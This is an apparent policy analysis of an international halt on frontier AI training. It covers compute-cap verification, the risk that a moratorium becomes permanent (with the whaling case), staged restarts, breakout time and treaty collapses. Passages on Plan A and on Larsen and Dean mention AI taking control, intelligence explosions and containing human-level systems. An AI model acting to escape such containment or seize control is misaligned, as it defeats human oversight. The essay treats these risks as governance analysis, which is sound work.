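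Finke suggests that the methods for checking a compute cap may have little in common with those for checking an exit condition. An inspectorate could spend ten years counting chips and still be unprepared to judge a safety case. The parties would have to train and pay a second group of specialists during the halt, long before they had a restart to approve.

Relaxing the cap would also make the original checks less effective. With current methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. During a halt, the technical body could slow those connections so that a data centre could serve customers but not train large models. Once it allowed some large training runs, the data centres used for them would need fast connections again, and inspectors would have to distinguish approved from unapproved training.

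A halt at the self-improvement threshold would be harder to enforce from the start than an earlier one. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. After that point, they argue, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Someone could be using an existing model to design a better training method, which inspectors would find much harder to detect than a large training run. A later halt would therefore need more intrusive monitoring than their draft provides, since it concentrates on preventing training.

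### What governments had agreed by late 2026

At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue". Negotiators of a treaty on superintelligence would have to agree on what the term means.

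In November, before the US and Chinese presidents' third meeting that year, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plans included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

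These steps resemble the early part of the path to a treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. In their second stage, the two governments set up secure channels, exchange confidential information each year about their most important AI systems, and give notice of major training runs. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short official notice of the September agreement, mentions the dialogue and the incident channel but no such disclosures or notices. Sharing test methods would still help prepare for a restart decision, because officials could discover where they disagree about evidence before they had to decide.

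Wider diplomacy focused on how people use AI. The Chinese official chairing the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) senior officials' meeting said in November that APEC members had reached an important consensus on AI. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) describes their focus as safe deployment and responsible application, which is a separate issue from when companies may develop more capable systems.

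The scientific bodies were advisory. In the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, experts from many countries summarise the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks but do not recommend policies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to produce yearly assessments of non-military AI. The United States opposed the panel's appointment in February 2026. Several governments' AI safety institutes had formed a network that runs joint tests, but China was not a founding member. A body like the UN panel could advise the parties to a future treaty, but it would first need staff who could test unreleased models and access to those models.

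## The risk that a halt never ends

If governments never manage to approve a restart, a halt could outlast the danger that prompted it. Some critics of pausing consider this a serious possibility, while some supporters think the technology is too valuable for anyone to give up for long.

### Barnett's two groups of moratoria

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that moratoria on technologies seem to fall into two groups: those that governments or scientists lift quickly and those that become indefinite bans. Barnett's examples of the first group were the pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, and the FDA's 2013 partial moratorium on genetic screening. The examples of indefinite bans were the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and many countries' restrictions on cloning people and on editing genes that children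 would inherit.

Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years with no predictable end. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law, or keep extending a temporary one. Germany, for example, suspended part of its nuclear power industry for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and then phased out nuclear power altogether. Regulators could also set requirements so strict that hardly anyone could meet them. Barnett's example was nuclear power in the United States, where new plants are legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990.

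Several of these cases fit the argument badly. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed in 1961 rather than becoming a ban, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. The 1963 treaty was a new agreement, and it allowed underground tests. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and its government had postponed the closures only months before Fukushima, so the three-month suspension revived an older policy. The FDA's order applied to one company, 23andMe, and the agency let the company's health tests back onto the market in stages between 2015 and 2017.

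Other moratoria belong in neither group. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. The US Congress barred new oil drilling leases off a growing share of the country's coast from the early 1980s until 2008. Barnett's method, applied in 2002, would probably have classed both moratoria as indefinite, because both were still in force and had no known end.

The cases suggest that a moratorium's length depends on who wants the activity to resume. Biologists were eager to resume recombinant DNA research, whereas few people want to clone a human and many think it wrong. AI resembles both, since companies would press hard for a restart while many Americans tell pollsters that developers should never build superhuman AI.

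### Grace's reply

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that AI progress would go very long without restarting after a pause. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

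Grace also objects that the worry assumes people today are much better at acting on their interests than people in the future will be. Those who think a halt should end once AI is safe could leave that decision to their successors, who will know more about the risks and benefits. Grace admits that the opposing view seems so strange that this reply may be missing something.

The reply leaves out the rules that future people would inherit. Even if most of them wanted a restart, a few governments might be able to block it. Future people might also choose as wisely as people today but have lost the engineers and investors a restart would need. The reply works better against the fear that people will lose interest in AI.

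It also raises the possibility that future people will keep the halt because they prefer the resulting world. People who want superintelligence built would regret that choice, but it would not mean the exit rule had failed. An exit rule fails if it keeps the halt in place after the danger has passed and most people want to resume.

### How the chance of restarting adds up

Suppose officials review the halt once a year, and each review has the same probability q of ending it. The chance that the halt is still in force after n years is (1 − q)ⁿ, and its average length is 1/q years.

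| Chance of a restart at each review | Average length of the halt | Still halted after 10 years | Still halted after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 11% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 35% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 82% | 67% |
| 0.2 at first, then falling by a fifth each year | No finite average | 39% | 35% |

These probabilities are illustrative, but they show how much the length of a halt depends on its yearly chance of ending. At 0.2, hardly any halts last 20 years, while at 0.02 two-thirds do. Officials might not notice the difference for some time, since even at 0.2 a third of halts would last through the first five reviews.

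The last row of the table shows why Grace and Barnett can disagree so sharply. If the yearly chance of a halt ending stays the same, however small, the halt will end eventually, but if that chance keeps falling, the halt may never end. In the table's example, the chance falls by a fifth each year, and about 35% of such halts last forever. Grace's argument implies that each generation gets a fresh chance to restart, whereas those who fear a permanent halt think each year of it makes restarting harder.

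Nobody would know at the outset how likely each annual review was to end the halt, so a long halt would also be evidence that the chance was low. Suppose that chances of 20% and 2% seem equally likely at first. If the halt is still in force after ten years, the probability that the true chance is 2% has risen from 50% to 88%. The estimated chance of a restart at the next review has fallen from 11% to 4%, even though the institutions have not changed.

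### What could keep the chance low

Barnett expected governments to keep extending a temporary halt by default and doubted that companies could meet a strict standard of proof within decades, or perhaps even centuries.

Whether a halt ends therefore depends heavily on the wording of the standard. Lifland's "high confidence" standard is demanding, but a judge could accept strong evidence that falls short of proof. If the rule required proof, the yearly chance of a restart might be close to zero no matter how much the evidence improved.

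Barnett also described how delay could lead to more delay. As the overhang grows, people will expect a bigger jump in capability when the halt ends. They may then be more reluctant to end it, which lets the overhang grow further.

A halt is likely to last longer when more bodies can veto a restart. If four bodies must all approve, and each independently does so with probability 0.67 in a given year, the chance of a restart that year is about 0.2. With ten such bodies, it is about 0.02. Adding six moderately favourable reviewers would turn a halt that usually lasts a few years into one that usually lasts decades. The voting threshold matters for the same reason.

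Some of the bodies needed to approve a restart may not exist when the halt begins. Carlsmith considers an international agreement much harder to design if it has to both stop progress ("red-lighting") and approve further steps ("green-lighting"). Countries would need shared institutions to test and approve new systems. Governments in a hurry could reasonably agree to stop first and work out approvals later. But if the later talks failed, every party could effectively veto a restart, with no procedure for using that veto responsibly.

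Some groups would gain from the halt and have reason to prolong it. Workers whose jobs are at risk from more capable AI would have good reason to oppose a restart, whatever the safety evidence. So would a country that expected its rivals to benefit more from the restart. Inspectors at the agency enforcing the halt would depend on it for their jobs, and a company with one of the best existing models might welcome protection from newer ones.

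Many of the people who would gain from a restart would be harder to organise than those who gain from the halt. People whose lives a future medicine could save don't know it, and some have not yet fallen ill. AI companies and their investors would lobby for a restart, so the balance of lobbying might not favour the halt at first. It could shift towards the halt if those companies shrank or moved into other businesses.

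**Lost skills and investment.** *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI progress depends on Moore's law and growing investment. Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, depends on the general progress of civilisation. Investment has a faster effect but depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market sentiment. wolajacy expects restarting to be difficult once momentum is lost, so that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of low funding and interest.

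Investors would probably leave more quickly if the halt had no clear end. They would be less likely to leave if existing systems stayed in use, because AI companies could still earn money from customers. The expertise of the staff who train frontier models is harder to keep, since much of it comes from recent practice. In 2023 and 2024, an American company finished two new nuclear reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, after decades in which the industry had built very little. The reactors were seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion, and inexperience was one of several causes.

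Still, the company finished the reactors. AI funding also collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. If the price of computation keeps halving every two to three years, as it has since 1945, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $60 million ten years from now, without any improvement in algorithms. A smaller group of investors could then fund a restart. The essay therefore gives a good reason to expect a slow restart, but a weaker reason to expect that AI progress would never resume.

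### Bostrom on pauses that last too long

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI risk a public issue, now also worries about delaying AI too long. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) warns that a brief moratorium could become a "de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without declaring it permanent.

A halt could go on forever through something like ordinary procrastination. Leaders could support launching superintelligence in principle but postpone it each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who reaches the cold water and keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Bostrom notes that a halt can also go on forever when everyone's preferences are consistent over time. People who are neither very old nor very sick may prefer to wait for decades because they expect to live long enough to benefit. After those decades,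 a new group of healthy people will be in charge and will have the same reason to wait.

Competition would normally keep a pause from lasting forever, because somebody else would go ahead. A permanent halt is more likely if one actor dominates or an international body has broad discretion over timing. Bostrom therefore expects the risk to depend on how the pause comes about. If a leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it results from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence rather than from a practical judgement by officials. A tightly enforced international ban carries the greatest risk, since AI development could not continue anywhere. A poorly enforced ban is less likely to last, but it would leave development to secret projects and uncooperative states.

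Bostrom also estimates how long a delay is worth having. The simplest version of the model compares the risk that superintelligence kills everyone with the ordinary deaths that happen while people wait for it. It assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years. The best time to launch, t*, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

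Here p₀ is the initial risk of catastrophe, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now.

If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a fifth each year (r is about 0.22), the best delay is 3.2 years, which gives people an expected 1,169 more years of life, compared with 1,120 if the launch happens at once. A delay of about eight years cancels that gain, and a longer one is worse than no pause. After a 20-year delay, the expectation falls to 863 years.

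In more detailed versions, where safety research speeds up once the actual system exists, the best option is often a pause of a few months to a few years. Bostrom would place this pause after developers can build superintelligence but before they fully deploy it. A halt at the self-improvement threshold would come earlier, so the total delay would also include the years needed to finish development after a restart.

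The results depend heavily on counting only the interests of people alive today, as Bostrom acknowledges. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later, and counting those lives favours a much longer wait. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that, on such a view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Even then, the delay has to end, because under a permanent halt future people would also miss out on the benefits of superintelligence.

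### The commercial whaling moratorium

The moratorium on commercial whaling is probably the clearest example of a temporary halt that outlasted its original test. By the 1970s hunters had nearly wiped out several whale species. In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission, a body of governments that regulates whaling, voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season.

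The decision required the commission to assess its effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and to "consider" other catch limits. But the commission did not have to adopt any. Doing so would take a three-quarters majority, so the limits would stay at zero if members failed to agree.

The commission's scientists spent years developing a safer way to set catch limits. Their method used past catches and surveys of whale numbers, and allowed no hunting of a stock that had fallen below 54% of its original size. They tested it on simulated whale populations over 100 years, including cases where the surveys were badly wrong. The scientists recommended the method unanimously, but in 1993 the commission failed to adopt it, and the chair of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest.

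In 1994 the commission accepted the method but decided not to use it until members had also agreed on a system of inspectors and observers. The demand was reasonable because whaling fleets had lied about their catches in the past, but it let governments opposed to whaling keep the moratorium by never agreeing on the details. The talks reached an impasse in 2006. By then many members objected to killing any whales, even within safe catch limits.

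In 2018 members of the International Whaling Commission rejected a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the commission the following year and began commercial hunting in its own waters. The moratorium is still in force, 36 years after the deadline for its review. If it had had a 20% chance of ending each year since 1990, the chance of its lasting this long would be about 0.03%.

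An AI halt could easily repeat parts of this history. Governments might accept a method for judging safety and then argue for years about inspections. They might halt AI because it is dangerous and later decide that building superintelligence is wrong even if it is safe. As with whaling, a promise to review the halt would not help much if a minority could block any change.

But an AI halt is less likely to become permanent than the whaling moratorium was. Commercial whaling was a small industry in decline by 1982, and other products had replaced most of what it sold. Few people outside the whaling countries lost anything from the moratorium. A halt on AI would cost some of the world's largest companies a great deal and could deprive billions of people of better medicine and higher incomes, so the pressure to restart would be much stronger.

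Whaling countries could also opt out of the moratorium. Norway formally objected, which exempted it under the commission's rules, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland rejoined the commission in 2002 with a reservation and resumed in 2006. The moratorium survived because the countries that most wanted to hunt could do so without persuading the others to lift it. An AI halt could hardly survive a similar exemption for the United States or China.

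In other respects, ending an AI halt would be harder. Scientists can count whales and model how quickly they breed, but they have no comparable measure of alignment. Whale numbers can also recover if people stop hunting them, whereas AI does not become safer unless researchers make progress. A commission that allows too much hunting can usually correct its mistake the next season, but governments that restart AI too early may not get that chance. They therefore have better grounds for caution than the whaling commission had.

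### Remedies

If a halt has an end date, people who want to prolong it have to act. The halt may still never end, because renewal can become routine. Since late 2015, a clause in the annual US spending law has prevented the FDA from considering trials that involve embryos with heritable genetic changes. The clause expires with the law each year, and Congress keeps renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

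The ban on offshore drilling leases also depended on annual renewal. It lasted about a quarter of a century, until petrol prices rose above $4 a gallon in 2008 and Congress let it lapse. Voters were angry about prices, and because the ban had an expiry date, its opponents did not need to pass a new law to end it. The ban ended more because of the price of petrol than because of any new finding about the safety of drilling. An AI halt that needed annual renewal could lapse during a recession or a military crisis, whatever the state of alignment research.

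The main problem with any remedy that makes a restart more likely regardless of the evidence is that it also makes a premature restart more likely. Suppose researchers need ten years to learn how to build the next systems safely. If the chance of a restart is 2% a year, there is an 18% chance that development restarts before they finish. Raising the yearly chance to 20% almost removes the risk of a permanent halt, but it raises the chance of a premature restart to 89%. A good remedy would increase the chance of restarting mainly once the evidence is favourable.

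**Scheduled votes** can do this if members vote on a specific proposal and have a safety assessment to consult. The whaling review only required members to consider a change. An AI treaty could require a recorded vote on the largest increase in the compute cap that the technical staff considered safe. If the staff considered no increase safe, members would have nothing to approve that year. Regular votes would also counter the procrastination Bostrom describes, because leaders would have to refuse openly instead of postponing the decision. They would do less about a veto, since a government determined to block a restart can vote no every year.

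A **duty to publish reasons for refusal** addresses that problem more directly. A government that voted no would have to state which condition was unmet and what evidence would change its mind. Researchers would know what to work on, and voters could see whether the government changed its reason each time somebody answered it. The duty would also expose objections unrelated to safety, such as a wish to protect jobs, which governments could try to settle separately.

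Publishing the conditions may not be enough, since the whaling commission said openly that it was waiting for an inspection system. Drafters could add a rule that once the parties accept a condition as met, they can reopen it only in response to new evidence. New conditions could require a larger majority than the original ones. That carries some risk, because research during a halt may reveal unforeseen dangers. The technical staff would therefore need the power to propose a new condition quickly.

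An outside court could enforce deadlines without judging safety. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the European Union had caused "undue delay" in approving genetically modified crops, but it did not decide whether the crops were safe. A similar body for AI could order governments to rule on an application within six months and leave the outcome to them, though it would need their continued support to function.

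None of these procedures would bring back engineers or investors. Governments could preserve some of the skills by funding the research and small training runs that a halt permits, and by employing the people who would later evaluate new systems. They could also publish what evidence a restart would require, so that investors could judge how far away one was. This would help sustain investment without committing anyone to a date, but companies that expected a restart would keep buying chips, which would add to the overhang.

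## Gradual restart and sudden collapse

If companies keep buying chips during a halt, they can train much larger models as soon as it ends. Regulators who plan a restart can release that extra capacity gradually. If the halt collapses because somebody cheats or walks out, nobody controls how fast the capacity comes into use.

### What builds up during a halt

The World Wide Web is a familiar example of an overhang. It spread so quickly because offices and homes already had computers, many of them with modems (Second Thoughts, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, 2026).

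In AI, the overhang could consist of chips, algorithms, data and skilled staff. The halt's rules determine which of these grow. The entries in this table are expectations, since nobody has observed such a halt.

| Kind of halt | Chips | Algorithms | Data | Skilled staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computing power serves customers | Grow | Improve slowly, mainly in running models cheaply | Accumulates if companies may prepare it | Lose practice at training |
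| Cap on the size of training runs | Grow | Improve, and go straight into permitted models | Improves, and goes straight into permitted models | Stay in practice on smaller runs |
| Ban on new data centres in one country | Grow slowly there, perhaps faster abroad | Improve | Accumulates | Stay in practice, or move abroad |
| Ban on making new chips | Level off, then decline as chips fail | Improve unless other rules limit research | Accumulates | Stay in practice on existing chips |

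Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months amounts to a 2.8-fold gain each year.

Forecasters often combine the two as effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra chips. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, an essay on forecasting AI progress, uses Epoch's figures to estimate that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. This is higher than the 7-fold growth from multiplying 2.5 by 2.8 because it uses the growth of training runs, which can outpace the supply of chips while companies devote a larger share of their chips to training.

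All these rates come from a period of racing. During a halt, investors would probably buy fewer chips, and researchers who could not test ideas at full scale would find fewer good ones. There are no comparable estimates for data or staff.

### A worked example

Suppose available computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and governments freeze the size of training runs for two years. When the freeze ends, developers have 2.5² = 6.25 times as much computing power as the limit allows. If the limit were then lifted all at once, the next models could use all of it.

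Governments could instead raise the cap fivefold a year. The ratio of available computing power to the cap would then halve each year, so the gap would close in log 6.25 / log 2, or about 2.6 years. By then, training runs would be about 70 times as large as during the halt.

In general, if the halt lasts h years, available computing power grows by a factor g each year and the cap by a factor c, the time needed to close the gap is

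h × ln g / (ln c − ln g)

A cap that rose threefold a year would take ten years to catch up. If it rose 2.5-fold a year, the gap would stay at 6.25-fold, and at any slower rate the gap would widen. A slower restart therefore gives people more time to notice problems, but leaves a larger overhang if the agreement fails halfway.

Better algorithms make a gradual restart harder. If they kept improving 2.8-fold a year during a two-year halt, developers could restart under the same cap and immediately train models that would previously have needed about eight times as much computing power.

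The cap that rises fivefold a year would also be less gradual than it looks. With the same algorithmic progress, it would raise effective compute 14-fold a year, slightly more than the 12-fold estimate for the race before the halt. To keep effective compute to fivefold growth, governments could raise the cap only about 1.8-fold a year, and the gap in chips would then widen indefinitely. To restart slowly and still use up the overhang, they would also have to limit chip purchases or algorithmic progress.

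### Restarting in stages

In a staged restart, regulators raise the limit in small steps, with an assessment after each one, and keep the power to stop again. A fivefold yearly increase could consist of two steps of about 2.2-fold or twelve of about 14%. Small steps make surprises less likely, but regulators should choose their size based on how long a proper assessment takes. If it takes six months, assessors can supervise only two steps a year, and twelve would mean approving increases before anyone had understood the previous ones.

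The power to stop again is most useful if regulators can use it without a new agreement. Increases on a fixed schedule are riskier, because they would continue through a deadlock. Stopping cannot undo everything, though. Regulators can order a company to delete a dangerous model, but copies may already have been stolen, and the company's researchers would still know how to build it.

A compute cap alone would not account for progress from better algorithms. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government measure the capabilities of the best models, including unreleased ones, with an index that combines many tests. Some tests would be private so that companies could not train for them. The government would adjust the limits in response to the results. If models improved faster than planned, regulators could tighten the limits even if nobody had exceeded the cap.

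Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit that regulators could adjust in this way. A company would log every job on its chips and sort them by whether they help make models more capable. An independent auditor would check the totals before the company published them. In one example, the company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 19% on customers and 4% on other research. A cap on the capabilities share would force it to move computing power to customers and safety work, and regulators could raise or lower the cap.

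Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a very rapid burst of AI progress driven by AI) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control, and would use it to set up something more durable. They also admit that in many cases it is unclear whether work counts as capabilities research.

A percentage cap also loosens as total computing power grows. If a company's total grew 2.5-fold a year, 15% of the new total would equal 64% of the original after about 19 months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the amount of research constant. If the rule lapsed, the company could switch its chips back from customers to research within days, more than quadrupling its capabilities research. The records would still be useful in a restart, though, because they would show whether developers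 were keeping to each new limit.

### How Plan A would loosen a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, gives the most detailed account of how governments might loosen a slowdown. In it, the United States and China cooperate to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress in their announcement that they are recommending this course, not predicting it.

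According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries first declare their computing infrastructure and stop all new training runs. Training resumes after long negotiations, under a rule called Total Research Transparency. Companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but they keep the weights secret. Governments can see what everyone is working on and agree to ban techniques they consider too dangerous.

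Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the next stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Both countries cap AI capabilities and raise the cap at the same time and by the same amount, so neither gains a lead from the restart. In the mid-2030s they pause again, when AI roughly matches the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and have them work on alignment for years before letting anyone build more capable ones.

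This second stop is useful and unusual, since most proposals assume the danger has passed once a halt ends. Plan A would let development resume while many alignment problems remained unsolved, on the theory that people can contain human-level systems and learn from them. But if containment failed at that level, the second stop would come too late.

The authors also favor resuming early because they doubt that a complete stop would last. They think even a well-run stop would plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade, so they want to do research on more capable systems while the agreement holds. They concede that someone who trusts the agreement to last, or expects little safety benefit from more capable AI, should prefer the complete stop.

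The scenario is much vaguer about how governments would decide what to permit. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider it acceptable, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents threaten and bargain until China agrees. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement is supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure. Governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle disputes.

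One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author also argued that shared information and a credible threat would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each case. That may be true, but it leaves Plan A without a judge or a default outcome. A country that opposed raising the ceiling would not know whether refusing would keep the old limit in force or end the agreement.

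### Breakout time

Breakout time, a common term in nuclear diplomacy, is how long a defector would need to get from what it already has to a dangerous capability. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from enough enriched uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, after a change of president. Iran later exceeded the limits, and by 2023 American officials put its breakout time at about two weeks.

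A halt on AI has to leave enough breakout time for inspectors to discover a violation and for governments to stop it. Raising the permitted level shortens this time faster than one might expect because a better model, unlike enriched uranium, also speeds up the work of producing the next one.

Suppose ten equal steps in capability separate today's models from dangerous ones. The table compares steps that always take a defector 12 months with steps that each take 20% less time than the one before.

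| Steps already permitted | Breakout time at a constant pace | Breakout time if progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 months | 54 months |
| 5 | 60 months | 13 months |
| 8 | 24 months | 4 months |

The numbers are illustrative. If progress speeds up, permitting half the steps uses up three-quarters of the breakout time. If inspectors needed six months to find a secret project and governments needed another six to shut it down, governments could safely permit five steps but not six, even if the models at the sixth step were harmless in themselves.

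Theft shortens breakout time further, since a defector with a stolen model starts at the permitted level. This is one reason Plan A keeps model weights secret. In the scenario's default forecast, AI goes from outperforming the best human experts to superintelligence in only two months.

Governments could lengthen breakout time by limiting how many chips any one party holds, or by deleting the most capable models. A staged restart usually shortens it, since each increase brings the permitted level closer to the dangerous one. Inspectors who were fast enough at the start may therefore be too slow a few steps later. Before each increase, regulators would need to check how quickly they could catch a defector and whether the new models were safe.

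### How a halt collapses

**Secret work.** Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips, leaving up to 1.5% for a hidden project. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. At the recent rate of algorithmic progress, it could match the AI of a paused world in about four years. The longer estimate is plausible because a hidden project could run few experiments, so it would probably find improvements more slowly. But the estimates differ enough that a government could not safely rely on having ten years.

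Ordinary technical progress makes secrecy easier. A model that needs a city-sized data centre today might eventually need only a university department's computers, which would be much harder for inspectors to find.

**An outsider catches up.** A country that never joined the pause can continue developing AI openly. The members may then abandon the pause because they fear falling behind, even if all of them would have preferred to keep it. They can wait longer if the outsider has few chips and cannot copy their models.

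**Withdrawal and a change of government.** A party can also leave legally after giving notice. This often happens because new leaders never believed in the agreement, as with the Iran deal. A ten-year halt would span at least two American presidential elections, and a new president might consider the danger exaggerated or the terms unfair.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 began as separate declarations by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, with no treaty or inspections. President Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the Western powers did.

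France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The other three did not immediately resume testing. But relations worsened, especially over Berlin, and in July 1961 Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists that testing would start again. The public learned of the decision on August 30, and the first test took place two days later.

The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including the largest ever. Its scientists had kept designing weapons during the moratorium, so they had many new designs to try. The United States carried out an underground test within about two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a large series of atmospheric tests. Nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

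This is the closest historical case to a sudden collapse of an AI halt. Testing restarted almost at once because the facilities and designs were ready, and the side that had prepared in secret gained several months. The collapse did not prevent a partial test ban two years later, in 1963, but an AI halt that collapsed near the self-improvement threshold might not leave that much time to try again.

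### The Washington Naval Treaty

The naval treaty gave much more warning. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed it in February 1922. It limited the size of their battle fleets and, with a few exceptions, banned them from starting new battleships for ten years. A later treaty extended the ban until the end of 1936.

Japan resented having to accept a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States, and gave notice on December 29, 1934. The treaty ended for everyone on December 31, 1936, nearly 15 years after its signing. (Finke has Japan giving notice after 24 years, which is a mistake.)

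Britain began building two battleships the day after the treaty expired. The United States and Japan followed later that year. Japan's ship, the *Yamato*, was nearly twice the weight the treaty had allowed, and designers had started work on it in 1934. After Japan refused in 1938 to disclose the size of its new ships, the United States, Britain and France raised the limit they had kept among themselves.

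The treaty's collapse started a slow arms race. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice, so other governments had time to pass budgets and build ships. Two years' notice would help less in AI, where a large training run takes only months.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each country could then be confident that its own missiles would get through, which reduced the pressure to build more.

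President George W. Bush took office in 2001 wanting a wider missile defence. In May he said publicly that the country needed to move beyond the treaty. He gave the required six months' notice in December, and the United States left on June 13, 2002. Construction of an interceptor base in Alaska began two days later, and workers installed the first interceptor there in July 2004.

Russia called the decision a mistake and announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never taken effect. No immediate arms race followed, partly because a small American defence could not stop Russia's large arsenal. The two countries had signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads weeks before the withdrawal. But the effects continued for years, and in 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, which he described as a response to the American withdrawal.

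In all three cases, the damage depended on how fast the forbidden activity could restart compared with how much warning the other parties had. Battleships and missile defences took years to build, while nuclear tests could resume in days. AI training would be closer to nuclear testing if data centres full of chips were already running.

### Whether to let chips accumulate

Plan A deliberately makes this problem worse by slowing algorithmic progress while letting the supply of chips grow. The rationale is that large models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in strings of numbers. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares the result to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

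In Davidson's reading of the plan, total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. A defector could also use every technique the governments had banned, since companies must publish their algorithms. By then, many more companies and countries would have the means to try.

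How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is already almost certain to kill everyone, speeding it up adds little harm. But if the risk of extinction was 10% and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion altogether, the plan could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

Plan A proposes a safeguard called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, so that each country could easily attack the other's. The chips would also need regular messages from the other country to keep running. If either side cheated, both would lose their computing power, and neither could use the overhang.

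Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the destruction if the other cheated. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking, but this plan works only if the victim of cheating attacks despite that fear. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. The first choice would wreck much of both economies, because the plan also requires destroying chip factories and robots. A government that hesitated for a few days might act too late.

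Evidence of cheating would probably also be disputed. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the essay's author points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a forbidden AI project was under way. A country less dependent on AI could also deliberately trigger the destruction to weaken its rival.

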